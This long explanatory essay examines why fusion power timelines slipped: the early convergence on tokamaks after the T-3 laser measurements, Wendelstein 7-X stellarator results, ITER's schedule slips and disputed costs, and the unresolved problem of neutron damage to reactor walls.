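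Lyman Spitzer's laboratory at Princeton specialised in stellarators, which had no open ends but still leaked plasma sideways across the magnetic field. The losses were close to those given by a formula that David Bohm had proposed in the 1940s, in which plasma spreads at *T*/16*B* square metres per second, with the temperature *T* in electronvolts and the field *B* in tesla. At 15,000 electronvolts and 5 tesla, the rate is 188 square metres per second, and a plasma 2 metres in radius would lose its heat in about 4 thousandths of a second. A typical reactor plasma has to keep its heat for around two seconds. The formula also predicts that hotter plasmas leak faster, so if it was a law of nature, magnetic fusion was probably hopeless.

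### How a tokamak works

Soviet physicists were working on a fourth design. Rosatom Newsletter's *Triple Fusion Anniversary* describes an early version as a glass ring inside a thick copper casing. Its builders expected a current through the plasma to heat it, and currents induced in the copper to keep the plasma off the walls. In 1957 Igor Golovin proposed the name "tokamak", from the Russian for "toroidal chamber with magnetic coils".

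Tokamaks and stellarators both bend a magnetic field into a ring. The coils crowd together in the hole of the ring, so the field is stronger there than at the outer edge. This unevenness makes nuclei drift up and electrons drift down, or the reverse. The separated charges create an electric field that pushes the whole plasma outwards into the wall.

The remedy is to twist the field so that its lines wind around the ring like the stripes on a barber's pole. A particle following such a line moves between the top and bottom halves of the plasma, so its drifts largely cancel. A tokamak gets the twist from the current in the plasma, and a stellarator from the shape of its coils.

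Physicists describe the twist with the safety factor *q*, the number of times a field line goes the long way round the ring for each time it goes the short way. For a plasma with a round cross-section,

*q* = *aB* / *RB*ₚ,

where *a* is the radius of the plasma, *R* the radius of the ring, *B* the field from the coils and *B*ₚ the field from the current. At full strength PLT, the Princeton tokamak of the 1970s, had a plasma 0.4 metres in radius in a ring of 1.32 metres, a field of 4 tesla and a current of 700,000 amperes. The current's field at the plasma's edge was therefore 0.35 tesla, and *q* was about 3.5. Doubling the current would have brought *q* below 2, where a tokamak plasma normally kinks and collapses like a pinch.

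A tokamak is fairly easy to build because the current in the plasma both twists the magnetic field and heats the plasma, and the coils can be simple and identical. But the current also causes most of the design's problems. Operators usually drive it with a transformer, which can push it in one direction for only a limited time, so a tokamak runs in pulses unless other equipment keeps the current going. The current also heats the plasma less well as the plasma gets hotter, because the plasma's electrical resistance falls. And the current can collapse in a few thousandths of a second. This is called a disruption, and it dumps the plasma's heat on the wall and puts large forces on the vessel.

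### A laser in Moscow

In the summer of 1968, at a conference in Novosibirsk, a team from Moscow's Kurchatov Institute presented results from T-3, a tokamak that had been running for about eight years. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, they reported a temperature of 10 million degrees and a confinement time of more than 10 milliseconds, ten times better than any other machine had achieved.

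After ZETA, Western physicists had good reason to be careful about the T-3 results. The Soviet team had measured the plasma's temperature indirectly, and a small number of very fast electrons could have made a cool plasma look hot.

Lev Artsimovich, who led fusion research at Kurchatov, suggested that the British come and check. Culham, the British fusion laboratory, had spent five years developing a way to measure a plasma's temperature with a laser. Free electrons scatter laser light, and their motion shifts its wavelength. At 1 keV a typical electron moves at about 4 per cent of the speed of light, so scattering spreads light of a single wavelength over tens of nanometres. The width of the resulting spectrum gives the temperature, and the brightness of the scattered light gives the density. The shape of the spectrum also shows whether most of the electrons are hot or just a few.

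Culham's director, Bas Pease, had a team ready by December. In the spring of 1969, Nicol Peacock, Peter Wilcock, Mike Forrest, Derek Robinson and their technician, Harry Jones, took 5 tonnes of equipment to Moscow. Robinson, who was 27, had studied turbulence in ZETA. The team had to open the ring to fit windows. They also had to mount the laser so that it would not vibrate. They ran into technical problems, and their hosts grew impatient. By early August they had fired the laser into 88 plasma shots, and ITER's account says most of the temperatures were around 10 million degrees.

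Peacock and his colleagues published the result in Nature in November 1969 as *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3*. They measured electron temperatures from 100 electronvolts to 1 keV, or roughly 1 to 12 million degrees, at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre. The figures agreed with those from other techniques wherever the team could compare them directly.

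The laser measurements confirmed slightly less than popular accounts suggest. They gave the temperature of the electrons, but fusion depends on the nuclei, which were at only about 0.3 keV in the data that Wurzel and Hsu later collected. Their triple product for T-3, 2.0 × 10¹⁶, implies an energy confinement time of roughly 2 to 7 milliseconds at the densities the British found, rather than more than 10. Even the lower figure is around ten times what Bohm's formula gives for a plasma of that size and temperature, so the formula was not a universal law.

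### The rush to tokamaks

Princeton decided at once to convert its largest stellarator, the C-Stellarator, into a tokamak. According to ITER, the rebuilt machine had matched T-3 six months later. Other laboratories in the United States, France, Japan and Germany followed. The French tokamak TFR, which started up in 1973, was about the size of T-3 but had a much more powerful power supply, and its electrons reached 3 keV. Princeton built PLT to test whether a bigger plasma would hold its heat longer, and later used it to heat nuclei to 7 keV.

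It is hard to call the early choice of the tokamak a mistake given the evidence at the time. Researchers had worked on the other designs for more than a decade, and T-3 was suddenly far ahead of them, as an independent measurement confirmed. The next 15 years were the most productive in the history of magnetic fusion, with the best triple product rising 6,000-fold.

Building similar machines helped because laboratories could check each other's results and pool their data. Physicists used data from dozens of tokamaks to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict how long a new machine will hold its heat. In the best-known law, from 1998, the energy confinement time scales with the current to the power of 0.93, the radius of the ring to the power of 1.97, and the heating power to the power of −0.69, so it falls as heating power rises.

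If engineers double every dimension of a tokamak but keep the field, the density and *q* the same, the current also doubles. At the same heating power, the plasma should hold its heat about 7.5 times as long (2 to the power of 2.9). If they also raise the heating eightfold, in line with the volume, the plasma should still hold its heat about 1.8 times as long. Nobody could have calculated this with any confidence from a collection of one-off machines.

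The same formula led designers towards very large tokamaks, since size was the most dependable way to improve insulation. Large machines take many years to build, and few countries can afford one, which makes it hard to do the frequent testing that Peter Turchi credits for the success of electric rockets.

### The designs left behind

The best-known casualty was the Mirror Fusion Test Facility at Livermore. Plasma leaks from the ends of a magnetic mirror, so the designers planned to plug each end with a smaller magnetic trap whose electric charge would turn escaping nuclei back. Smaller machines had made this work only at low density. Livermore finished the $372 million facility in February 1986, and the Department of Energy closed it immediately. Nobody ever ran a plasma experiment in it, so the government learned almost nothing from it about whether the idea worked.

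Britain made a similar choice on a smaller scale. In December 1988 the government decided to cut its fusion programme by £5 million over three years, a quarter of its budget. It protected funding for JET, the large European tokamak, so the cuts fell on other work, including the reversed-field pinch, a descendant of ZETA. Windridge quotes a senior source at Culham who called this "silly", because other techniques "may in the long term have better potential".

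Both decisions came while budgets were shrinking, so they are also evidence for the view that fusion lacked money. The two explanations work together here. When a budget grows, a favoured design and its rivals can all expand, but a government that has to cut will naturally protect the machine with the best results. A modest preference for tokamaks in 1970 could therefore lead governments to nearly abandon the alternatives by 1990, even though no one had shown that they couldn't work.

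The field also narrowed its choice of tokamak designs. In the late 1980s some physicists wanted compact machines with very strong magnetic fields, such as Italy's IGNITOR, and others wanted large machines resembling a reactor. The compact ones looked riskier because nobody had shown they could operate at very high temperatures. Most of the effort went into the large option, which became ITER. Windridge blames much of the wait for ignition on this preference for scientifically safer but big and expensive approaches. She consults for Tokamak Energy, which is pursuing the compact approach.

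### The stellarator returns

Stellarator research continued during the rush to tokamaks, mainly in Germany and Japan, and stellarators now offer the best test of what was lost by choosing tokamaks early. Because they need no large plasma current, they avoid the main cause of disruptions. Dinklage (2026) explains in *The PULSE regime* that they also avoid the limit on how long a pulse can last.

Early stellarators leaked plasma partly because their magnetic fields had weak spots that trapped particles and let them drift out. In the 1980s physicists worked out how to shape the field so that these drifts nearly cancel, but the coils that produce such a field are twisted into complicated shapes. Wendelstein 7-X, in Greifswald, Germany, has a ring of 50 superconducting coils, each about 3.5 metres high. According to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Ten years of Wendelstein 7-X* (2025),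 engineers needed supercomputers to calculate the coils' shapes. Assembly began in 2005 and took ten years. The first plasma, in December 2015, lasted a tenth of a second and reached a million degrees.

The machine has improved quickly since then. Grulke, Acton and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Wendelstein 7-X high-performance operation*, report the results of two campaigns between September 2024 and May 2025:

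| Measure | Best result | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Heating energy in one pulse | 1.8 gigajoules over 363 seconds | 18 gigajoules over 30 minutes |
| Plasma pressure as a share of magnetic pressure | 2.8 per cent | 4 to 5 per cent |
| Triple product (keV s per cubic metre) | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²¹ (power plant) |

During the 363-second pulse, the net current around the ring stayed below 3,000 amperes, less than half a per cent of PLT's. A cooling fault in the microwave heating system ended the pulse, not a plasma instability. This is good evidence for the stellarator's main claimed advantage, which is stable operation without a large plasma current.

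These three results came from three different kinds of plasma, but a power plant would have to meet all its targets at once. The team reached the highest pressure share by weakening the magnetic field by about a third, in pulses that lasted up to 6.5 seconds. The record triple product lasted about two seconds, the longest the machine's neutral beams could run.

A fourth type of plasma traded some performance for a longer duration. In the 43-second pulse of May 2025, operators fired about 90 pellets of frozen hydrogen into the plasma and sustained roughly half the record triple product, or about a fiftieth of what a power plant needs. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics announced this as a world record for long pulses. Within a month, it added that JET, before it closed, had held comparable values for up to 60 seconds in experiments that JET's team had not yet published. The institute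 now calls the two machines joint leaders. The 43-second result is still impressive because JET's plasma had three times the volume, and a larger plasma is easier to keep hot.

Now that the improved coils have largely fixed the old leak, turbulence carries most of the heat out of an ordinary Wendelstein 7-X plasma. Grulke and colleagues found that concentrating the fuel in the centre cuts the turbulent leak about fivefold, which is why the pellets help. *Pellet-Size Scaling of Quasi-Steady-State Plasma Performance in Wendelstein 7-X* (Fujii, Villalobos Granados and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pulse in which the first few pellets, together with extra heating, raised the stored heat from about 0.4 to 1 megajoule, but the gains levelled off after about the fourth pellet.

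Pellet size had varied by accident during the two campaigns, partly because the injector was misaligned, so the researchers could compare large pellets with small ones. The heat that a plasma could sustain rose in proportion to pellet size to the power of 0.68. If that trend continues, doubling the pellet size would let a plasma sustain about 60 per cent more heat, but nobody knows how far the trend extends.

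The machine will need up to 30 megawatts of heating to reach its pressure target, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Wendelstein 7-X* (2026). It has room for only 12 microwave sources, and the best one so far delivers 1.3 megawatts. In January 2026 the institute and its partners began a three-year project to develop 2-megawatt sources, and the project manager calls that timetable "very ambitious". The institute's *Wendelstein 7-X Call for Proposals* lists further campaigns for September to December 2026 and February to April 2027.

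### What the early choice cost

Stellarators are about 40 years behind tokamaks on the triple product. The Wendelstein 7-X record of 2024 is slightly below what Alcator C achieved in 1984 and about a seventh of TFTR's 1995 figure. Someone who thinks physicists chose the tokamak too early could attribute this gap to neglect, since stellarators have obvious advantages for a power plant but had to wait decades for a large modern machine.

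But much of that delay was unavoidable. No government could have built Wendelstein 7-X in 1970, because neither the theory behind its coils nor the computers needed to design them existed. Stellarator researchers have also borrowed heavily from tokamaks. For example, physicists tested their models of how pellets evaporate against a database of tokamak experiments. The Greifswald team now measures its plasma's temperature about 100 times a second, using the method that Peacock's group brought to Moscow.

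The avoidable delay probably came later. By about 1990 physicists knew how to design a good stellarator, but Wendelstein 7-X did not run until 2015, and no second machine of its size and type exists to check its results. Better funding might have saved stellarator research ten or fifteen years. The losses to mirror and pinch research are harder to estimate, because nobody built the machines that would have shown whether those designs' problems were fixable.

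### What early convergence predicts

If a field converges on one design too early, it should progress quickly on its shared measure of performance and discover the design's limits late, once the machines are large and expensive. Tokamaks fit the first prediction very well, since their triple product rose rapidly for 15 years and then slowed.

Disruptions fit the second half only partly. Soviet physicists had seen them in small tokamaks by the early 1960s, so the problem was known early, but the damage a disruption could do grew with later machines. The magnetic energy of the current grows with the size of the ring and the square of the current. ITER's planned current of 15 million amperes will store about 2,000 times as much energy as PLT's did, inside a wall with only about 30 times the area. Disruptions that were a nuisance in a small experiment can wreck parts of a power plant, but researchers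 had little reason to give them priority while they were judging machines by the triple product.

If money was the only problem, spending more on tokamaks should have been enough. If the field settled on the tokamak too early, extra money would have produced better tokamaks with the same weaknesses, and some of it would have done more good on other designs. The first machine to pass scientific breakeven was NIF, a laser rather than a tokamak, which gives the second view some support, although NIF owed its funding to weapons research.

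Early convergence on one design cannot explain the whole record, because the dates began slipping before laboratories converged. Bhabha forecast fusion power within 20 years in 1955, but in 1968 David Rose expected it to take another 25 to 35 years. Between those forecasts, laboratories had been trying pinches, mirrors, stellarators and tokamaks side by side.

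## The case that one giant project set the pace: ITER

From the mid-1980s, countries that had chosen the tokamak also committed to a single machine. At their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev resolved to develop fusion energy "for the benefit of all mankind", as Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* recounts. The result was ITER, which China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together. According to this explanation of the delays, governments held back the next steps towards a power plant to wait for ITER, which then ran almost two decades late.

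### What ITER is for

ITER's designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds. Each pulse would release 200 gigajoules, about 2,900 times JET's record. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) also lists the goals of reaching a *Q* of at least 5 in steady operation and proving that all the systems of an industrial-scale fusion machine can work together.

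At a *Q* of 10, helium nuclei would supply two thirds of the plasma's heat, a far larger share than in any tokamak so far.

ITER will not generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) notes that it may draw about 300 megawatts on top of the power used to heat the plasma. Even with turbines, 550 megawatts of heat would yield only about 220 megawatts of electricity at 40 per cent efficiency, less than the machine would use.

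Governments planned to build a demonstration plant, usually called DEMO, after ITER. The European Commission (2010) expected DEMO to produce electricity around 2040 and commercial use to start around 2050. This order made sense because ITER has nearly ten times the volume of the largest existing tokamaks, and its expected performance rests on scaling laws fitted to smaller machines. Governments did not want to pay for a power plant before finding out whether those laws held at ITER's size. ITER would also be the first machine to test ways of breeding tritium. But if DEMO's designers need ITER's results, each year of delay to ITER also delays DEMO by a year.

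### Always ten years from first operation

ITER took 21 years to get from the Geneva summit to a treaty. The United States left in 1998 because of the €10 billion price, and the other partners halved the cost with a revised design in 2001. The United States came back in 2003, but the partners then spent 18 months deadlocked over where to build the reactor.

| Year | Plan | First operation | Years away | D–T operation | Years away | Estimated construction cost |
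|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Geneva summit | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1998 | First full design | – | – | – | – | €10 billion |
| 2001 | Revised design | – | – | – | – | €5–5.9 billion |
| 2006 | Treaty | 2016 | 10 | – | – | €5.9 billion |
| 2012 | Revised date | 2020 | 8 | – | – | About €15 billion (2010) |
| 2016 | New baseline | 2025 | 9 | 2035 | 19 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | New baseline | 2034 | 10 | 2039 | 15 | €5 billion more |

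Most of these figures come from Physics World's timeline. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) also gives 2016 as the original date for first operation, and is the source of the €20 billion estimate. World Nuclear News gives 2018, which would have been 12 years away in 2006.

Between 2006 and 2024, ITER's predicted date of first operation slipped 18 years, from 2016 to 2034. The predicted wait was therefore 10 years at both dates, constant like the wait in the joke that fusion is always 30 years away.

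The comparison is too harsh on ITER because the milestone has changed. The first plasma planned for 2025 was to be a brief hydrogen test at 100,000 amperes, less than a hundredth of the 15 million that ITER needs, after which workers would have resumed assembling the machine. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, called that first plasma "rather symbolic". Under the 2024 plan, ITER will start later but with its divertor, which handles the exhaust heat, and the blocks that shield the vessel already installed. Researchers will then run experiments for 27 months before the next shutdown.

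Later milestones slipped much less:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan | Slip (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 9 |
| Full plasma current | 2033 | 2036 | 3 |
| Fusion in pure deuterium | About 2035 | 2035 | About 0 |
| D–T operation | 2035 | 2039 | 4 |

D–T operation matters most for a future power plant, and it did get closer. The 2016 plan put it in 2035, 19 years away, and the 2024 plan put it in 2039, 15 years away, so the date slipped by half a year per year. At that rate, ITER would start using tritium in 2054, though two plans are far too few to establish a trend.

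ITER's main goal is a *Q* of 10, not D–T operation itself. *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026), a talk by two of the project's staff, gives 2044 as the target date. If ITER meets it, 59 years will have passed since the summit.

### Why ITER ran late

ITER's members supply about nine tenths of the machine as finished parts rather than money. Europe is responsible for five elevenths of the construction and each of the other six members for one eleventh. Each member has an agency that orders parts from its own industry. Members wanted this arrangement because it teaches their companies to build fusion machines, but it leaves the central organisation dependent on factories it doesn't control.

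ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and weighing 440 tonnes. Europe was originally due to make seven and South Korea two, but in 2016 Korea took over two of Europe's. Korea delivered its four between 2020 and November 2024. Europe's last sector arrived in October 2026, 16 years after manufacturing began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). Before installing a sector, workers must combine it with magnet coils and heat shields into a module, which can contain parts from three ITER members.

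Crews lowered the first module into the assembly pit in May 2022. Inspectors had found that the edges where some neighbouring sectors meet deviated from the design, and engineers decided that welding them together in the pit would be too difficult. The repairs were slow, and no module went back into the pit until April 2025.

The cooling pipes on the heat shields also leaked. These shields sit between the vessel and the superconducting magnets, which have to stay extremely cold. Chloride corrosion had cracked the pipes. Abreu and Pitts say the fault would have made the finished tokamak inoperable, so finding it early was lucky. Workers replaced pipes and machined two millimetres off the panels to remove any remaining corrosion. On the outer shields, they are abandoning the pipes they can no longer reach and adding new ones.

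In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator halted ITER's assembly because of concerns about radiation shielding. The halt was brief, but ITER's staff then had to win back the regulator's trust. The 2024 plan splits D–T operation into two phases so that the staff can demonstrate safety in steps. In the first phase, ITER is allowed to produce only 1 per cent of the neutrons planned for its lifetime, or about 3 × 10²⁵. That is enough for 47 hours at full fusion power, or some 420 full-length pulses.

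The pandemic set ITER back by closing factories, delaying shipping and making parts harder to inspect, but first plasma had already slipped nine years by 2016. ITER's managers also said as early as October 2020 that they could not meet the 2025 date.

Unrealistic planning caused more of the delay. Barabaschi admitted that earlier plans had been "too optimistic" and that managers could have foreseen some of the difficulties, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* (2024). In 2014, an independent review had warned of "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. The 2016 baseline then included no reserve for surprises. Agence Europe reported that the European Commission thought a reserve of up to 24 months appropriate, but even that would have moved first plasma only to 2027.

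The 2024 plan also changed the material of the first wall, the surface facing the plasma, from beryllium to tungsten. Tungsten melts at 3,422 degrees Celsius, compared with 1,287 for beryllium, and wears away more slowly. Beryllium also traps tritium, and tungsten is a likelier choice for a power plant. But tungsten atoms that get into the plasma radiate away a lot of heat, so the planners changed the heating systems to compensate.

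Managers already knew that the old schedule had failed when they made this change, and they used the extra time to improve the design, so the change should not be counted as a major cause of the delay. It also spares them an expensive replacement of the wall later. Still, it illustrates a problem with decades-long projects. When ITER's construction began, physicists had much less evidence that a large tokamak could run well with tungsten walls. A machine that takes 30 years to build will keep falling behind the research it is based on, and its managers have to choose between building an outdated design and changing it.

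### Why nobody agrees on the cost

In November 2026 the trade publication NucNet put ITER's cost at €22 billion, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). A year earlier, the EU's auditors had put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. Europe pays for less than half of the construction, so the two figures must measure different things.

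The main difficulty is that ITER has no single budget. The members value each part in a special unit of account to check that everyone contributes a fair share. ITER's *PDD 7 Resources* explains that these values come from a cost estimate the designers standardised across countries, not from the factories' later bills. Korea and Europe can therefore get the same credit for similar vessel sectors while paying very different amounts. In 2024 Barabaschi refused to give a total cost because of the "complexity" of these contributions.

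One way to estimate the total cost is to assume that every member pays European prices. In 2010 Europe expected to spend €6.6 billion on construction, and dividing that by its share of five elevenths gives €14.5 billion. ITER's *The world's largest Erector set* uses a similar method but gets about €13 billion. Dividing the latest European figure the same way gives €57 billion, which is probably too high because many parts cost less elsewhere and Europe's spending may include more than its share of construction.

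Cost estimates also use the prices of different years. Research Professional News (2018) reported that construction costs had risen by 82 per cent since 2010. This matches the increase in Europe's share from €6.6 billion to €12 billion, both of which Agence Europe gives in 2008 prices. Inflation alone would make the figure for the same work considerably higher in 2025 prices.

Europe's own figures at least show that the cost rose. In 2001 it expected to contribute €2.7 billion to construction, according to Research Professional News (2017), and by 2010 it had raised its limit to €6.6 billion. Politicians complained, and in 2016 a European Parliament committee voted unanimously against approving the project's accounts (EU Reporter, *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project*, 2016), but Europe kept paying.

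ITER counts against the view that fusion's delays come from a lack of money. American magnetic fusion in the 1980s and 1990s never received the budgets its planners had asked for. ITER's largest funder gave it several times what the planners had first asked for, and it still missed its dates. More money did not help engineers notice corroding pipes sooner or get seven national agencies to work as one. A defender of the funding explanation could reply that the original request was far too low, so managers were always short of what the work required. That is plausible, but it would mean that the planners did not know what they were building.

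### Ahead of the latest schedule

ITER has done much better since the 2024 plan. Crews installed the sixth of the nine modules in July 2026 and the seventh on 25 and 26 November, about six months ahead of schedule. The seventh was the first they had to lower between two installed modules, with less than five centimetres of clearance on each side. The last two should follow by spring or early summer 2027.

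The teams have also got faster with practice, which is rare in a project that builds most things once. Abreu and Pitts report that assembling one module took 18 months in 2021, while a more recent one took six and a half.

The wider indicators are good but less dramatic. ITER (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the project had reached 192 of its main milestones, compared with 188 planned, and that spending was within budget. These figures start in January 2024, when managers already knew about the misfitting sectors and cracked pipes and could allow for repairs. They show that the new plan is more realistic than the old ones, but not whether the old delays were avoidable.

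The hardest assembly work is still to come. Once all nine modules are in the pit, crews have to align them and weld them into one airtight ring, and the trouble in 2022 began at the joints between sectors. The plan allows until March 2033 to finish assembly and close the cryostat, the container around the machine, and another 18 months to test everything. The six-month lead is encouraging, but one serious welding fault could use it up.

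### Should everyone have waited?

Critics argue that large projects slow a whole field down because they absorb money and talent, freeze a design early and give researchers few chances to learn from failure. Windridge complains about big, scientifically safe machines, and Turchi about infrequent testing. Both complaints apply to ITER, whose engineers will have waited almost three decades after the treaty to test their first version.

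ITER takes up a large part of fusion budgets. The EU allotted €5.61 billion to it for 2021 to 2027, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*, and the auditors doubt that Europe can sustain its rising contributions. By comparison, the EU's new partnership with fusion companies will start with €154 million, half of it from industry.

ITER's defenders reply that no smaller organisation could have created the industry that fusion needs. *F4E Highlights 2025* (2026), a report by Europe's ITER agency, Fusion for Energy, counts more than 1,400 contracts, worth over €7 billion, with at least 3,000 companies and laboratories. Manufacturers have finished 19 superconducting coils, each 17 metres tall and weighing about 360 tonnes. Before ITER, nobody had enough orders to justify making such coils. The project has also opened its documents to private fusion companies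 and released modelling software for anyone to use. Sibylle Günter of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics told Physics World that she knew of no other project that would examine the challenges as comprehensively.

Private companies do use the supply chain that ITER created, but most of the people who make this case work for ITER or for institutes closely tied to it, and nobody can know how the past 20 years would have gone without it. A better objection is that building the supply chain helped delay ITER, which was always an industrial training programme as well as a machine. Spreading the work across seven members trained more companies than a central purchaser would have needed, and it also created more interfaces where parts could fail to fit.

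The defence also gives much stronger reasons for building ITER than for making other plants wait for it. European planners tied their schedule closely to ITER's, and both slipped. In 2010 they expected electricity from DEMO around 2040, but by 2019 they expected to start it up only in the 2050s. Over roughly the same period, ITER's planned first plasma moved from 2016 to 2025.

The British STEP plant and the pilot plant that the US National Academies proposed both have target dates around 2040, about four years before ITER is due to reach a *Q* of 10. Even if ITER keeps to its schedule, their designers will have to make almost all their decisions without its most important result.

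Europe has now moved the same way. On 2 December 2026 the EU published its first fusion strategy, which calls for governments to develop a magnetic pilot facility in parallel with ITER, according to the European Commission's *First EU Fusion Strategy seeks to deliver a Moonshot ambition* (2026). The facility is meant to be running by the early 2030s, possibly before ITER. It would not generate electricity, and the governments that want it would have to pay for it. The Fusion Industry Association, which represents private companies, welcomed the strategy but warned that public projects must not compete with commercial fusion, according to World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026).

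ITER therefore explains a good deal of the European record since 2006 and much less of everything else. It can't explain why forecasts slipped between 1955 and 1985, and the American dates of the 1980s moved because Congress cut the budget. Later forecasts didn't all follow ITER's schedule either. In the texts that Takeda and colleagues collected, the average date for a demonstration plant stayed at about 2041 between 2013 and 2023, while ITER's official date for first plasma slipped by five years.

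When one project sets the pace, its official dates tend to stay fixed for years and then jump. Managers need every member's agreement to change a baseline, so they keep the old date long after they have stopped believing in it. ITER's managers knew in 2020 that first plasma in 2025 was impossible, but the members had no replacement date until 2024. In 2023, the official schedule still put start-up two years away, when it was at least eleven years away.

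## The case that plasma was never the hardest part: neutrons, materials and tritium

Even if ITER had opened on time and reached its planned gain, nobody would know whether the walls of a power plant could survive years of neutrons, or whether the plant could make its own fuel. Some engineers have argued since the early 1980s that problems like these are the main reason fusion power stays distant. In their view, physicists put most of their effort into the plasma, where they could measure progress, and left the other requirements for a power plant untested.

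### "The Trouble with Fusion"

Lawrence Lidsky, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, made this argument in *Technology Review* in 1983. *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion* (Stacey, 1999), a point-by-point reply to the field's critics, quotes his verdict that "Even if the fusion program produces a reactor, no one will want it." Lidsky had worked on fusion for about 20 years, and his mentor, David Rose, had expected in 1968 that fusion would be on the grid by about 2003.

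Lidsky accepted that D–T fusion might well succeed as science, but he objected that its neutrons damage the structure around the plasma and make it radioactive. The plasma therefore needs a thick blanket and shield, which make the machine large, complex and unreliable. He estimated that the first wall had to be about 3 metres from the plasma's centre, and that the blanket, shield and magnets brought the total to about 5 metres.

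He also objected to fusion's low power density, the heat a reactor produces per cubic metre. Stacey accepts that a fusion plasma needs about ten times the volume of a fission core for the same nuclear power. A fission reactor also spreads its heat over the surfaces of thousands of thin fuel rods, but everything a fusion plasma emits has to pass through a single wall. Lidsky calculated that, for the same rate of heat transfer, this wall would receive ten times as many neutrons as fission fuel does.

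Stacey, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, replied that the extra volume is essentially vacuum and that the price of electricity matters more than the size of the machine. Better ways of running tokamaks had also made smaller plants plausible. He cited a design for a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, with a ring radius of 5.6 metres and a first wall only 1.4 metres from the plasma's centre.

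Shrinking the reactor addresses Lidsky's complaint about size, but a smaller wall has to take more neutrons per square metre, which makes the damage worse. A plant with that output needs about 2,500 megawatts of fusion power, of which 2,000 leave the plasma as neutrons. The wall would have an area of about 300 square metres if the plasma had a round cross-section, or perhaps 450 with the taller shape of modern tokamaks. Each square metre would face 4 to 7 megawatts of neutrons, compared with about 0.6 in ITER.

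Lidsky wanted researchers to switch to fuels that produce few or no neutrons. Stacey had a stronger answer to this proposal. He calculated that, at a given pressure, any other fuel yields 50 to 100 times less power than D–T and needs 25 to 50 times better confinement. Almost all the energy of a neutron-free fuel would also reach the first wall as heat, whereas D–T neutrons carry four fifths of their energy through the wall and deposit it in the thick structure behind it.

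John Holdren, Barack Obama's former science adviser, makes a similar case in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated 2026). He wrote his doctoral thesis on plasma theory and co-chaired the 1995 presidential review that called a demonstration reactor by about 2025 reasonable, given enough money. But he now bets against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, and worries that companies rushing to market will lock in designs that turn out to be dead ends. He also admits that he has not followed the field closely since 2017.

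Holdren describes the problems beyond breakeven as "not much easier" than breakeven itself, a more careful claim than that plasma was never the hardest part. No tokamak has reached breakeven yet, so it is too early to say whether breakeven or the problems beyond it are harder.

### What neutrons do to a wall

Engineers measure neutron damage in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times that each atom in a material leaves its place because of a collision. A 14.1 MeV neutron that hits an iron nucleus head-on gives it about 7 per cent of its energy, or 970 keV. An iron atom needs only about 40 electronvolts to leave its place in the crystal, so the struck atom sets off a cascade of further collisions. The standard estimate of the number of atoms displaced is

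*N* = 0.4 × *T* / *E*,

where *T* is the energy that the struck atom spends on collisions and *E* is the energy needed to displace one atom. If *T* is 100 keV, a single neutron displaces about 1,000 atoms. Most settle into a regular position again within trillionths of a second. The gaps and stray atoms that remain form clusters, which harden the steel and can make it swell.

Fast neutrons also change some of the iron into other elements and release hydrogen and helium inside the metal. Helium hardly dissolves in steel, so it forms bubbles in the gaps and along the boundaries between crystal grains. The bubbles weaken these boundaries and make the steel crack more easily, which engineers call helium embrittlement.

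A third effect is activation, in which a nucleus absorbs a neutron or loses a particle and becomes radioactive. Developers have responded with steels that leave out the elements that form the longest-lived radioactive products. Stacey expected the remains of a fusion plant to qualify as low-level waste that operators could bury near the surface or even recycle, but Holdren thinks they will probably need long-term management. Both agree that the inside of a working plant would be intensely radioactive.

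### The doses nobody has tested

A common rule of thumb is that 1 megawatt of fusion neutrons per square metre, sustained for a year, causes about 10 displacements per atom (dpa) in steel. This allows a rough comparison between existing machines and future plants. The European figures are the test doses in a talk by Królas (2024), and the others are estimates based on this rule.

| Exposure | Dose (dpa) |
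|---|---|
| JET's record pulse of 69 megajoules | 0.0000001 |
| ITER, whole planned lifetime | 3 |
| Europe's DEMO, lower and higher test doses | 20 and 50 |
| Stacey's 1,000-megawatt plant, one year at full power | 45–65 |

JET would have had to repeat its record pulse about 200 million times to reach 20 displacements per atom (dpa), a measure of neutron damage. ITER is supposed to prepare the way for power plants, but it won't get close to that level either. Even if it proves the plasma physics, it won't show how long a power plant's walls last.

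Researchers have taken steel samples to tens of displacements per atom (dpa) in fission reactors, but most fission neutrons are too slow to produce much helium in iron. In other experiments, they fire beams of heavy ions, hydrogen and helium at a single sample. *Evolution of cavities in BCC-Fe with coexisting H and He* (2025) reports that most such experiments have found that the three kinds of damage reinforce one another and strongly affect swelling. One found larger cavities in Eurofer97, a European steel developed for fusion. Testing for displacement and helium separately could therefore be badly misleading. But ion beams penetrate only a few thousandths of a millimetre, and engineers need to know how a solid piece of steel bends and breaks.

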